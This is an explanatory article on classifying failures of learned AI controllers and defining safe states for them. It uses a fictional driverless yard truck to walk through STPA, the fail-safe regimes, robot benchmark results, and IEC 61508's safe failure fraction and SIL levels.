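# Classifying how learned AI controllers fail and whether safe states can be defined for them

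## Learned controllers, failures and safe states

A controller is a device or program that keeps a machine or process behaving as intended by measuring its condition and sending it commands. A thermostat does this for a room and an autopilot for an aircraft. Control works in a loop. Sensors measure the controlled system, the controller works out a command from the measurements, and actuators such as motors, valves or brakes carry the command out. The system changes and the loop repeats, often many times a second.

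The running example is a fictional driverless truck that moves trailers around a goods yard, and its figures are illustrative. Its top speed is 5 m/s (18 km/h), and people work on foot nearby. Cameras and other sensors feed a controller that chooses speed and steering, and the motor, brakes and steering gear carry out its commands. Delay matters as much as the choice of command. If 0.2 seconds pass between a camera image and the brakes engaging, the truck travels a metre at top speed before it begins to slow.

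### What training changes

For most of the history of automatic control, engineers wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands. A controller for a heated tank, for example, might open the steam valve in proportion to the gap between the measured and desired temperatures, and an engineer with a physical model of the tank can prove that the temperature settles. A learned controller gets its rule from training. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) notes that the behaviour of such systems comes essentially from large volumes of data, not from fixed programmed rules.

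Developers can train a controller in several ways. In imitation, they record human drivers and fit a neural network that reproduces the driver's command from the same sensor picture. Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and the training procedure adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. If the reward favors quick deliveries and penalizes near misses too lightly, the resulting truck will pass close to people.

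A language model, a program trained to predict text, can also act as a controller. Developers give it a list of tools, such as functions that send an e-mail or change a database entry. The model outputs a request for one of them, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text. The loop is the same as the truck's, except that the controlled system is a mailbox, a database or a brokerage account.

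All these routes make a safety argument harder to build. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that much of such a controller's behavior is determined by its training data rather than by an explicit specification. The argument then depends on the data being representative, which is difficult to guarantee because dangerous situations are rare and costly to record. Conditions may also drift away from the data after training. Engineers also can't easily tell why a deep network issues a particular command, which complicates the kind of proof available for the heated tank.

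### Faults, failures and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Suppose a solder joint cracks in the truck's speed sensor. The crack is a fault. It causes an error when the computer holds a speed of 2 m/s while the truck is moving at 4 m/s. The failure occurs when the truck enters a bend too fast as a result. If the truck had been parked, the crack could have stayed dormant for weeks, without causing an error.

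Documents differ in how they order these terms, so it helps to check which order each one follows. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adopts definitions from a software engineering standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, the reverse of the sequence above. Its definition of failure is more useful for learned controllers: the system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits.

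A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the truck heading towards a person too fast to stop in time. Definitions of harm vary in scope. Hess and colleagues define it as injury to people and damage to property or the environment, while the definition in the automotive standard ISO 26262 is limited to injury to people. Khlaaf's account of safety also covers monetary assets. If these were excluded, a trading program could do almost no harm.

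Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Hess and colleagues split it into factors:

A_H = P_S|C × P_C|E × P_E|HB × R_HB

R_HB is the rate at which the system behaves hazardously. P_E|HB is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, P_C|E the probability that the event cannot be controlled, and P_S|C the probability that an uncontrolled event ends in severe harm. A_H is the acceptance criterion, the level below which designers have to keep the risk. A safe state reduces the risk by lowering P_C|E. If a reliable emergency stop cuts the share of critical events that cannot be controlled from one in ten to one in a hundred, the risk falls tenfold, even though the controller misbehaves as often as before.

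A learned controller can fail without a broken part. For example, a worker in a grey rain cape might crouch beside a trailer to check its coupling, when nearly everyone in the truck's training images stood upright. The camera could deliver a sharp picture and the computer could execute every instruction correctly, but the network's weights could still produce the output that the lane is clear. The truck would then drive on at 5 m/s and hit him, and a technician who inspected it afterwards would find no faulty parts.

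Engineers call such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design or the specification causes harm although nothing has broken. Definitions of failure differ on whether to include it. Avižienis and colleagues recognise that a service can fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. ISO 26262 ties failure to a fault, so under its wording the truck has not failed, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this sort. Learned controllers need the wider definition, under which the collision is a failure.

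Khlaaf goes further, arguing that a system can cause harm by fully meeting its specification. Her example is an automated car required to take up the proper lane before a turn, which it could do by cutting in sharply. The safety requirement has to be derived separately, by asking how the manoeuvre affects others. In her example, it forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

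### Why older machines rely on a safe state

For many machines, engineers long had a simple response to any failure, which was to stop the machine. A mechanical power press drives a slide down onto sheet metal with enough force to crush a hand. *Mechanical power presses*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires friction brakes that engage by themselves and need outside power to release. On presses whose clutch can disengage mid-stroke, the clutch must release and the brake must engage if the clutch loses power. Where the rule requires a reliable control system, a failure in that system must not interfere with normal stopping, and it must block the next stroke until someone corrects it.

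If a light beam guards the press, the rule also requires the beam's distance from the die to exceed the press's stopping time multiplied by 63 inches per second, the assumed speed of a hand. For a press that stops in a quarter of a second, that distance is nearly 16 inches (40 cm). OSHA bans presence-sensing devices on presses with full-revolution clutches, which, once tripped, carry the slide through its whole stroke. These presses are just as harmless when stationary, but they cannot stop on demand.

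Railway signalling follows the same reasoning. US federal regulations require a "closed circuit" design for every control circuit that affects train safety. *Principle, closed circuit*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as a normally energised circuit whose interruption sends the controlled function to its most restrictive condition. A cut wire therefore switches the signal to its most restrictive aspect, typically red, just as a train on the line ahead would, and the next train stops.

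With these designs, engineers don't need to predict whether a wire will corrode or a relay will burn out, because every such failure leads to the same harmless state. This works only if a harmless state exists, which depends on the controlled system. Switching off the computer of a parked truck endangers nobody, but switching off the same computer in an aircraft that cannot fly without it may kill everyone on board. A safe state is therefore a condition of the controlled system in which the risk is acceptable and stays acceptable for as long as necessary. Any test for a safe state has to determine whether the system can reach it and remain there.

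A learned controller can also fail without triggering the closed circuit, which responds only to an interruption. The network that fails to detect the crouching worker still has full power and delivers its commands on time, so nothing trips. Even where a safe state exists, something other than a loss of power has to put the truck into it.

### Three questions about a learned controller

Anyone who has to approve such a controller, or review someone else's approval, therefore needs to know which of its failures are dangerous. A failure is dangerous if, in the situation where it occurs, it creates a hazard or disables a protection against one. Otherwise it is safe. For example, if the truck brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag, the failure is safe in an empty lane but dangerous with a forklift close behind.

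The next question is whether there is a safe state to go to from wherever the failure occurs. The last question is which standards apply and what evidence they require. IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, underlies many of the industry standards, but much of this material was written for equipment that breaks. It therefore fits the case of the crouching worker poorly, as does the standard vocabulary for responses to failure.

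### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers classify systems by what they do after something goes wrong, but they have used the labels loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found many publications on automated vehicles that used the labels without defining them. Some definitions of "fail-operational" required full service to continue. Others required only that a core function survive long enough to reach a defined state, so a supplier who uses the label could mean either.

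Their own taxonomy distinguishes cases by whether a fault is present, whether the system can maintain a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether it performs at the nominal level, which they expect of a fault-free system. They define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk.

| Regime | Fault present | Safe state maintained | Function provided | Performance |
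|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | no | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | yes | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | yes | no | none required |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | no | either | irrelevant |

A yard truck that loses one of its cameras is fail-operational if a spare covers the same view and the truck carries on at 5 m/s. It is fail-degraded if it keeps hauling trailers at 2 m/s because it sees less. It is fail-safe if it brakes to a standstill and stays there without unreasonable risk. It is fail-unsafe if it keeps driving at full speed without the lost camera's view.

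The label depends on where one draws the system boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system with two motors. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism cuts its torque to zero, so motor A alone is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply the full nominal torque, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to drive safely. In their second example, the normal driving function of an automated car is fail-unsafe, but the car is fail-safe because a separate emergency system brings it to a halt. Stolte and colleagues state that this classification assumes the halted car is in a safe state, and they leave the proof to further research.

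A label also holds only for a particular combination of faults. Twenty distinct faults can combine in more than a million ways, and one uncovered combination within the assumed range invalidates a label for the whole system. Stolte and colleagues call it challenging "to say the least" to know them all, and they concede that dividing faults into discrete items may be impractical in complex systems.

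For learned controllers, the taxonomy has a more serious gap, which the paper also acknowledges. The regimes assume that the specification is sufficient, that the technology's limits are fully described, and that a fault-free system can always maintain a safe state. The truck that hits the crouching worker has no fault, so the first criterion puts it in the top row of the table, as operational. The definition of a safe state still applies, since it is meant to cover insufficient specifications as well, and the regime names remain convenient for describing a response. But a claim that a learned controller is fail-safe means little unless it also covers wrong commands from intact equipment, which can't be identified from a list of parts.

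### Open and closed environments

How completely engineers can list the wrong commands depends on the environment. In a closed environment, they can specify every possible situation in advance. Railways come close to being one. *Signal control circuits; requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists only four groups of conditions for showing the most restrictive aspect: a train or car in the block (the stretch of track that the signal protects), a switch out of position, a derailing device out of position, or a de-energised relay or circuit.

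An open environment also contains situations, objects and events that nobody anticipated, and specifying it completely at design time is impractical. Road traffic is the standard example. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that test driving alone would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles to show that an automated car is acceptably safe, because the situations that matter are so rare. Designers can narrow the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend the system to work. Under ISO 21448, they repeatedly refine that domain and the specification as they discover new triggers of hazardous behaviour. This process takes time and cannot guarantee that they find every trigger.

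The yard is an open environment even though it has a fence, a gate and a speed limit. Its operator can specify the permitted speed, the lighting and the types of trailer, but not every posture a person may take beside a trailer or everything a person may be carrying. Next winter's rain capes, for example, may be a colour that is absent from the training images.

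## Listing the ways a learned controller's commands can cause harm

The truck's commands (drive, brake and steer) are easy to list, but nobody can list every situation that might arise in the goods yard. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards set out in Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), builds its list of failures around a controller's commands. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three AI systems, including a reinforcement-learning controller that sets insulin doses with no human in the loop. They found that the main concepts carried over, with adjustments for models whose workings are hard to inspect.

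The analysis has four steps. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system. Second, the analyst diagrams the control structure, showing which commands each controller sends and what feedback it receives. Third, the analyst identifies the situations in which each command would be unsafe, and fourth, looks for causes.

For the truck, three hazards are enough to start with. In H1, the truck is heading towards a person too fast to stop in time. In H2, the truck and another vehicle or a structure are approaching each other too fast to avoid a collision. In H3, the truck moves while someone is working on it or its trailer.

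### Four kinds of unsafe command

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give a command when it is needed, or give it when doing so causes a hazard. It may give a suitable command too early, too late or out of order. If the command has a duration, such as holding the brake, the controller may also stop it too soon or apply it for too long.

| Command | Not given | Given when it causes a hazard | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
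|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | A worker is crouching in the lane ahead (H1) | The lane ahead is empty and a forklift is close behind (H2) | Braking begins when the worker is only 2 m away (H1) | The brake releases at 1 m/s with the worker still in front (H1) |
| Drive | The truck is standing in the path of a reversing lorry (H2) | A worker is between the truck and its trailer (H3) | The truck pulls away before the worker has disconnected the air line (H3) | The truck keeps pushing after the trailer has reached the dock (H2) |
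| Steer | A parked trailer juts into the lane (H2) | The truck swerves round a puddle towards a walkway (H1) | The truck turns before its trailer has cleared a corner post (H2) | The truck holds its turn beyond the bend and heads for the walkway (H1) |

Each entry needs a context because no command is always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never have included a command that was. Leveson and Thomas write each entry in five parts: the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard. Written out in full, the first cell of the table is "the learned controller does not provide the brake command while a worker is crouching in the lane within stopping distance [H1]."

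In the first row, the truck brakes too late. It is moving at 5 m/s, so it covers a metre during the 0.2-second delay before it begins to slow. If the controller commands braking 2 m from the worker, only 1 m is left to stop in. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, here 25/2 = 12.5 m/s². Tyres can't deliver that on tarmac, so the truck hits the worker even though the controller gave the right command.

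A late command caused a fatal accident long before learned controllers. Thomas (2018) describes a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993. Its software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. The aircraft touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway, so the wheel brakes came on four seconds late and the thrust reversers nine seconds late, when the aircraft was 1,525 m along a 2,800 m runway. Two people died, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

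STPA assumes the worst case. Even if the yard truck has a separate emergency brake, the entry for the missing brake command stays in the table, because the emergency brake may also fail or react too late. The resulting list is longer than a list of likely accidents and does not show which entries matter most.

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete". A command is either absent or present, and a command that is present can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Leveson and Thomas count braking too weakly, or steering the wrong way, as commands that cause a hazard when given. The proof covers only the kinds, so the analyst still has to think of the situations and, in the fourth step, the causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for that step, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in the analysis.

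### How a learned model comes to give a wrong command

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces a failure through a chain of conditions. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture leave an insufficiency in the model, which does no harm until a particular input, the triggering condition, exposes it and the model produces a wrong output. A later processing step may catch the error, for example by checking whether the output is plausible. If it doesn't, the system takes an unsafe action.

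For the crouching worker, the limit is that the training images include too few crouching people, and the triggering condition is his posture. A second check might compare the model's output with distances to solid objects measured by a laser scanner. Without such a check, the truck drives on. An engineer could prevent this by adding images of crouching people to the training data or by adding the scanner.

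Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here i is an input from the set I of all inputs, and M(i) is the system's output for it. A is the assumptions about the surroundings, and G is what the system guarantees. Whenever an input meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantee. For the truck, the assumptions might include working lights and a clean lens, and the guarantee might be a brake command in time to stop for any person in the lane. The input with the crouching worker meets the assumptions, so the missing brake command breaks the contract.

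Writing G is the hard part. Burton's example is the requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road, which doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or obscured a pedestrian the system must detect, or how many consecutive misses are tolerable. Nobody can check the contract for every input, so the engineer has to infer from tests and other evidence that it holds.

Burton developed the model for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples before deployment, and expects, but has not shown, that it extends to reinforcement learning. The model excludes hardware and software faults, which existing standards cover. A list for the truck therefore also needs entries for faults such as the cracked solder joint.

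### Causes peculiar to learned controllers

Training fits a network's outputs to the training examples and leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely unchecked. In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) measured how unfamiliar inputs affect a small robot arm controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They recorded 1,200 demonstrations by human operators, trained five such models on them, and ran 2,892 trials on the real arm.

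Certain combinations were deliberately left out of the training instructions. For example, the training data included instructions about an upside-down striped cup and showed the arm moving an upside-down white cup, but no instruction mentioned an upside-down white cup. Three models completed the full 900 trials each, succeeding in 67.5–73.3% of trials with familiar combinations and 40.7–52.0% of trials with withheld ones. On a matched set of the withheld scenes, success rose from 41.7–60.8% to 81.7–89.2% when the instruction just named the object, so the arm could usually make the movement. Similarly, the truck in the yard might fail to detect a crouching person in a grey cape even if its training images included crouching people and people in grey capes.

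Training can also reward the wrong thing if the score omits something people care about. Robot benchmarks commonly count a run as successful once the object reaches its goal, even if the arm sweeps a salt shaker off the counter on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored simulated runs against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force and a 15-degree tilt for an object being moved. Fifteen controllers with success rates above 90% still broke a limit in 18–28% of their runs.

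In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues trained one controller further, using their safety labels to mark which behaviour was preferable. Its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. Training on these labels can therefore correct some of the unsafe behaviour, although more than 9% of runs remained unsafe.

Confident misperception is harder to catch at run time. Many networks attach a confidence figure to each output, and a designer may have the truck slow down whenever the figure is low. This helps only if the figures are accurate, which by Burton's test means that about 80% of all detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If the network is confident and wrong, the truck does not slow down. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) lists a Chinese face-recognition system that mistook a woman's photograph on the side of a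 bus for the woman herself and publicly shamed her for jaywalking.

Tien-Smith and colleagues found something similar in robots when they gave three models instructions that no object on the table could satisfy. The models should have stayed still, but they did so in only 3 of 180 trials. The trials recorded the robots' movements but not the models' confidence, so we can't tell whether a confidence threshold would have stopped the arm.

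Because each command changes what the sensors measure next, small errors can also feed back through the loop as oscillation. In preliminary runs, two of the five controllers in *Spa-Bench* produced a rapid jitter that interfered with grasping. The researchers smoothed the commands with a filter:

ã(t) = 0.25 a(t) + 0.75 ã(t−1)

The model's command is a(t), and the arm carries out ã(t), which is mostly the previous value. After a sudden change in the model's command, the filtered command takes eight steps to cover 90% of the change. Tien-Smith and colleagues exempted the gripper to avoid closing it late. If the truck issued ten commands a second and its engineers put the same filter on the brake, a full braking command would take 0.8 seconds to reach 90% strength. At top speed the truck can travel almost 4 m in that time, so the filter would fix one problem listed in the table but cause another.

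Updates are a further cause. A network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so training that improves one can damage another, and tests of the old version no longer cover the new one. In an extreme case described by Scott and Yampolskiy, Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning from Twitter users after its release and was posting racist messages within hours. *Spa-Bench* compares two versions of the robotics model GR00T-N1.7. The version whose language component was frozen during training succeeded in 81 of 120 familiar trials, while the version in which training changed every component succeeded in 25. The two also differed in learning rate and in how the researchers had trimmed the recordings, so the gap has several possible explanations. An operator who receives a new version of the truck's software often can't tell which change altered its behaviour either.

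Finally, an operator may run one model on many machines. If twenty trucks carry the same network, all twenty miss the crouching worker in the grey cape, and adding a twenty-first as a backup doesn't help. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several parts or machines at once. Different models can also share a weakness if they learned from the same data. In *Spa-Bench*, three models of different design, all trained on the same demonstrations, failed all 150 counting trials that required a withheld combination. They had succeeded in 55–60% of trials with familiar combinations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to the same risk when a model that predicts the results of actions shares its data with the model that judges them.

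### What counts of robot failures show

Tien-Smith and colleagues also gave each failed trial one of nine labels, choosing the problem most directly responsible. With withheld combinations, the pattern depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Failures | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a given number of objects in the bowl | 150 | The arm did not act (148) |
| Pick an object by its position in a row | 79 | The arm went for the wrong object (74) |
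| Pick an object by its state, such as open or closed | 77 | The arm chose the right type of object but the wrong one (75) |

In STPA terms, nearly all the counting failures are cases where the model did not give a needed command. A test that looks only for unwanted movement would have missed them. When asked to put one object in a certain position relative to another, the models correctly stayed still in 75–95% of trials where it was already there. When the object was nearby but in the wrong position, they corrected it in only 5–15% of trials. The models appear to have learned to stay still whenever the two objects were close together.

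Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, used the same type of low-cost arm in a smaller study. They tested four controllers on four tasks, with 20 trials of each pairing, or 320 in all. Average success rates ranged from 32.5% to 56.25%. In more than 90% of each controller's failed trials, the arm repeated movements without making progress. *FailureSpot* (2026) also describes robots repeatedly trying the same grasp. Yu and Qiu's controllers recovered from errors in 3% to 31% of opportunities.

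Comparing such figures requires checking how the researchers counted. Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial received one primary label, but the four percentages for one controller add up to 300, so their table must count several labels per trial. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), annotators labelled each failure by its earliest causal error. If an arm gripped an object off-centre and then drifted off course, they would record a bad grip, while a *Spa-Bench* evaluator could record the drift if they judged it more directly responsible. Both *Spa-Bench* and Yu and Qiu's study also used one cheap tabletop arm, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a truck would fail. The labels are more useful for suggesting failures to consider for the truck's own list.

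### Cause, command or effect

An analyst can also organise the list by cause. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts do this for hardware by going through the parts and asking how each could break and what would follow. Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because it relies on parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas a software failure has a definite cause that only a design change can remove. Burton keeps the procedure but replaces broken parts with insufficiencies in the model, which answers some of this objection. Listing by cause helps to identify a repair, but it misses insufficiencies that nobody has discovered and harm that arises from interactions between components. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path, and then has too little time to stop because of a delay. An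 analyst who listed these errors separately might judge each one tolerable.

A list organized by effect records harm whatever its cause. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 simulated tasks built for this purpose, with hazards before, during and after the movement. In one, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can. If the robot just takes the can, the bottle falls, but a conventional check records a success because the can reaches the plate. Researchers find only the effects they measure, however. For example, the limits Fan and colleagues used don't cover closeness to people, which is the truck's main danger. Luo and colleagues add that a robot can achieve a low rate of violations by hardly acting.

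STPA's list by command is the easiest of these to check for gaps, because an analyst can see whether every command has an entry, or a reason for having none, under all four kinds. The list misses harm that involves no command. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not typically capture purely physical relationships, such as fire spreading from one component to another. If the truck's battery catches fire next to a loaded trailer, that hazard does not fit under any command in the table above.

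For a learned controller, it makes sense to organize the table by command and add columns for cause and effect. The crouching worker then takes up one row: the brake command is not given, the training images included too few crouching people, and the truck strikes a person. Both columns are useful because accident reports usually start from the effect, and the engineers who retrain the model need the cause.

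### Incidents that fit no row

Once the truck is running, its operator can try to assign every accident and near miss to a row. Suppose the truck brakes for a drifting plastic bag and stops across the yard's fire lane. The incident belongs under braking that causes a hazard, but it doesn't match H1, H2 or H3. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe command without a matching hazard as a sign that a hazard may be missing. The analyst adds H4, in which the truck blocks an emergency route, and goes through all the commands again. This adds an entry for not giving a drive command while the truck is standing in the fire lane.

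Another incident might show that the list is missing a command. If the truck releases a trailer on a slope and the trailer rolls away, the error is in the list's first line, which omits the truck's fourth command, to uncouple. More often, the list includes the command and the hazard but not the situation, such as a worker lying under a trailer to free a jammed support leg. If the four kinds are complete, no incident caused by a command should require a fifth column.

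This check works only with incidents that weren't used to write the list. Tien-Smith and colleagues drew up their nine labels after the trials, from the evaluators' notes, so naturally every failure fit one. The yard's operator should settle the list before sorting new incidents. If 6 of the first 20 near misses fit no row, and only 1 of the next 20 fits no row after the list is revised, the list is improving. It may still miss incidents that arise when conditions change, such as when the winter capes arrive.

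## Sorting the failures and estimating their rates

A table of unsafe commands shows the yard's operator what can go wrong with the truck, but not how often. Standards such as IEC 61508 limit the rate of dangerous failures, so the operator has to sort the failures into classes and estimate a rate for each. Estimating these rates takes far more driving than most people expect, and some engineers doubt that a trained network has a failure rate.

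### Four classes of failure

Engineers developed the usual failure classes for safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic units and valves that shut down a chemical plant or an oil well in an emergency. As Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (2006), a safe failure leaves such a system able to do its job and typically causes a false alarm or a needless shutdown. A dangerous failure stops the system from acting when needed. Either kind is called detected if the system's own diagnostics reveal it during operation, and undetected if it stays hidden until the next periodic test.

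A shutdown system is meant to act only in an emergency, while the truck's controller operates the steering and brakes continuously and can create a hazard by itself. The classes still apply to the truck if "dangerous" includes creating a hazard and "detected" means that a monitor flags the failure in time for the truck to respond.

Suppose the controller fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours of driving. In 60% of these failures the truck stops unnecessarily, which is safe for now. The other 40% are dangerous. A monitor detects 90% of the dangerous failures and stops the truck.

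| Class | Example from the yard | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, detected | The truck brakes for a plastic bag in an empty lane, and a laser scanner shows nothing solid ahead | 6 × 10⁻⁵, including safe undetected failures |
| Safe, undetected | The truck brakes for a shadow in an empty lane, and nobody finds out why | Included above |
| Dangerous, detected | The network misses a crouching worker, but a check against the laser scanner stops the truck in time | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
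| Dangerous, undetected | The network misses a worker lying below the scanner's beam, and the truck drives on | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last row matters most. It amounts to one failure in 250,000 hours.

In a chemical plant, periodic tests limit how long a failure can stay hidden. A technician who closes a shutdown valve once a year will find out if it sticks. But a weakness in a network can go undetected through any number of inspections, because only tests that include a situation that triggers the weakness will reveal it. The truck could pass every annual inspection if none of them included a person in a grey cape crouching in front of it.

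### The safe failure fraction

IEC 61508 condenses the classes into one number, the safe failure fraction (SFF):

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous detected failures and λ_DU the rate of dangerous undetected failures. For the truck, the fraction is (6 × 10⁻⁵ + 3.6 × 10⁻⁵) / 10⁻⁴, or 96%.

The formula counts a dangerous failure as safe if it is detected. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that this assumes immediate repair, along with measures that protect the plant in the meantime. For example, a plant may have three pressure sensors and shut down when any two indicate a problem. If diagnostics find one sensor faulty, the system can let either of the remaining two trigger a shutdown. The equivalent measure for the truck is to stop.

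The standard uses the fraction alongside the failure rate. Each safety integrity level (SIL) has a band of permitted rates, which the lecture slides in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements* give as follows:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
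| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The hourly column applies to the truck's controller, which runs continuously. Its rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour puts the truck in the SIL 1 band. The other column is for equipment that acts less than about once a year, such as a last-resort emergency brake.

The fraction then caps the level that engineers may claim for a design. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, the cap is meant to stop an overly optimistic rate from justifying too simple a design. The cap is stricter for type B components. A component is type B if engineers can't fully describe how it fails or how it behaves under fault, or if they lack dependable failure data for it. A neural network would be type B. For a type B component without a backup, a fraction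 below 60% permits no level, 60–90% permits SIL 1, 90–99% permits SIL 2, and 99% or more permits SIL 3. The truck's 96% would permit SIL 2, but its failure rate supports only SIL 1, and the lower level applies.

Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical terms, limits the *safe failure fraction* to random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear. The truck's failures come mostly from its training, so using the fraction for a learned controller extends it beyond its official meaning.

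### Raising the fraction without making the truck safer

Suppose that, after a software update, the truck makes another 10⁻⁴ needless stops an hour, all of them harmless. The total rate of failures doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, of which 1.96 × 10⁻⁴ are safe or detected, so the fraction rises from 96% to 98%. People in the yard are no safer, because the rate of undetected dangerous failures is still 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. With 3 × 10⁻⁴ extra stops an hour, the fraction would reach 99% and the cap would rise to SIL 3. Lundteigen and Rausand noted this loophole in 2006 and thought it was probably an unintended effect of the standards.

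The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 closed part of the loophole. According to *Safe vs Dangerous*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, the edition counts a failure as safe only if it trips the system into a safe state or makes a trip more likely. The calculation excludes failures with no effect on the safety function, so a manufacturer can no longer improve the fraction by counting irrelevant circuitry. Failures that cause a needless stop still count as safe, because such a stop is a trip.

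The fraction can also fall when a design becomes safer. The engineer at Analog Devices describes a chip that fails dangerously if its ground pin loses contact. Adding a second ground pin makes the chip safer. But under one reading of the definitions, the loss of either pin is a dangerous failure, and because that loss is very hard to detect, the fraction falls.

Comparing two products by their fractions is therefore risky. A rival truck with 10⁻⁵ failures an hour and a fraction of 80% would have 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures an hour, half as many as the truck with 96%. A buyer should ask for λ_DU as well as the fraction. Reliability engineers have questioned the cap for years. Yoshimura and Sato (2008), in *Safety Achieved by the Safe Failure Fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508*, examined how it affects the rate of hazardous events, and Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints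 in IEC 61508*, asked whether such constraints work as intended.

### When stopping is the hazard

The calculation so far treats every stop as harmless. The truck makes 6 × 10⁻⁵ needless stops an hour and another 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ when its monitor catches a dangerous failure, or 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ in all. If 10% of these stops are themselves hazardous, they add 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. The total becomes 1.36 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high even for SIL 1. The total exceeds the SIL 1 limit once more than 6.25% of the stops are hazardous.

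If 10% of the additional 10⁻⁴ stops an hour from the software update are also hazardous, the dangerous rate rises to 2.36 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, but someone who assumes that all stops are safe would still calculate a fraction of 98%.

A stop can also cause harm after the truck has come to rest. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that recovering from a safe failure may be hazardous in some situations. In the yard, someone may have to walk into a traffic lane to restart the truck.

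### Classifying a command in its situation

The same needless braking command may or may not cause a collision, depending on how closely a forklift is following the truck. Suppose the truck brakes at 4 m/s² from its top speed of 5 m/s and stops in about 3 m. The forklift is loaded and moving at the same speed. Its driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s² to avoid losing the load, so the forklift needs about 11 m to stop. If it starts 10 m behind, it stops short of the truck. If it starts 5 m behind, it hits the truck at about 3.5 m/s.

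The unit to classify is therefore a command in a situation, as in the table of unsafe commands. The table's dangerous entries can then share one formula:

λ_D = Σ r_s × p_s

Here r_s is how many times per hour situation s occurs, and p_s is the probability that, in that situation, the controller gives a dangerous command that no monitor corrects. The sum runs over all dangerous entries.

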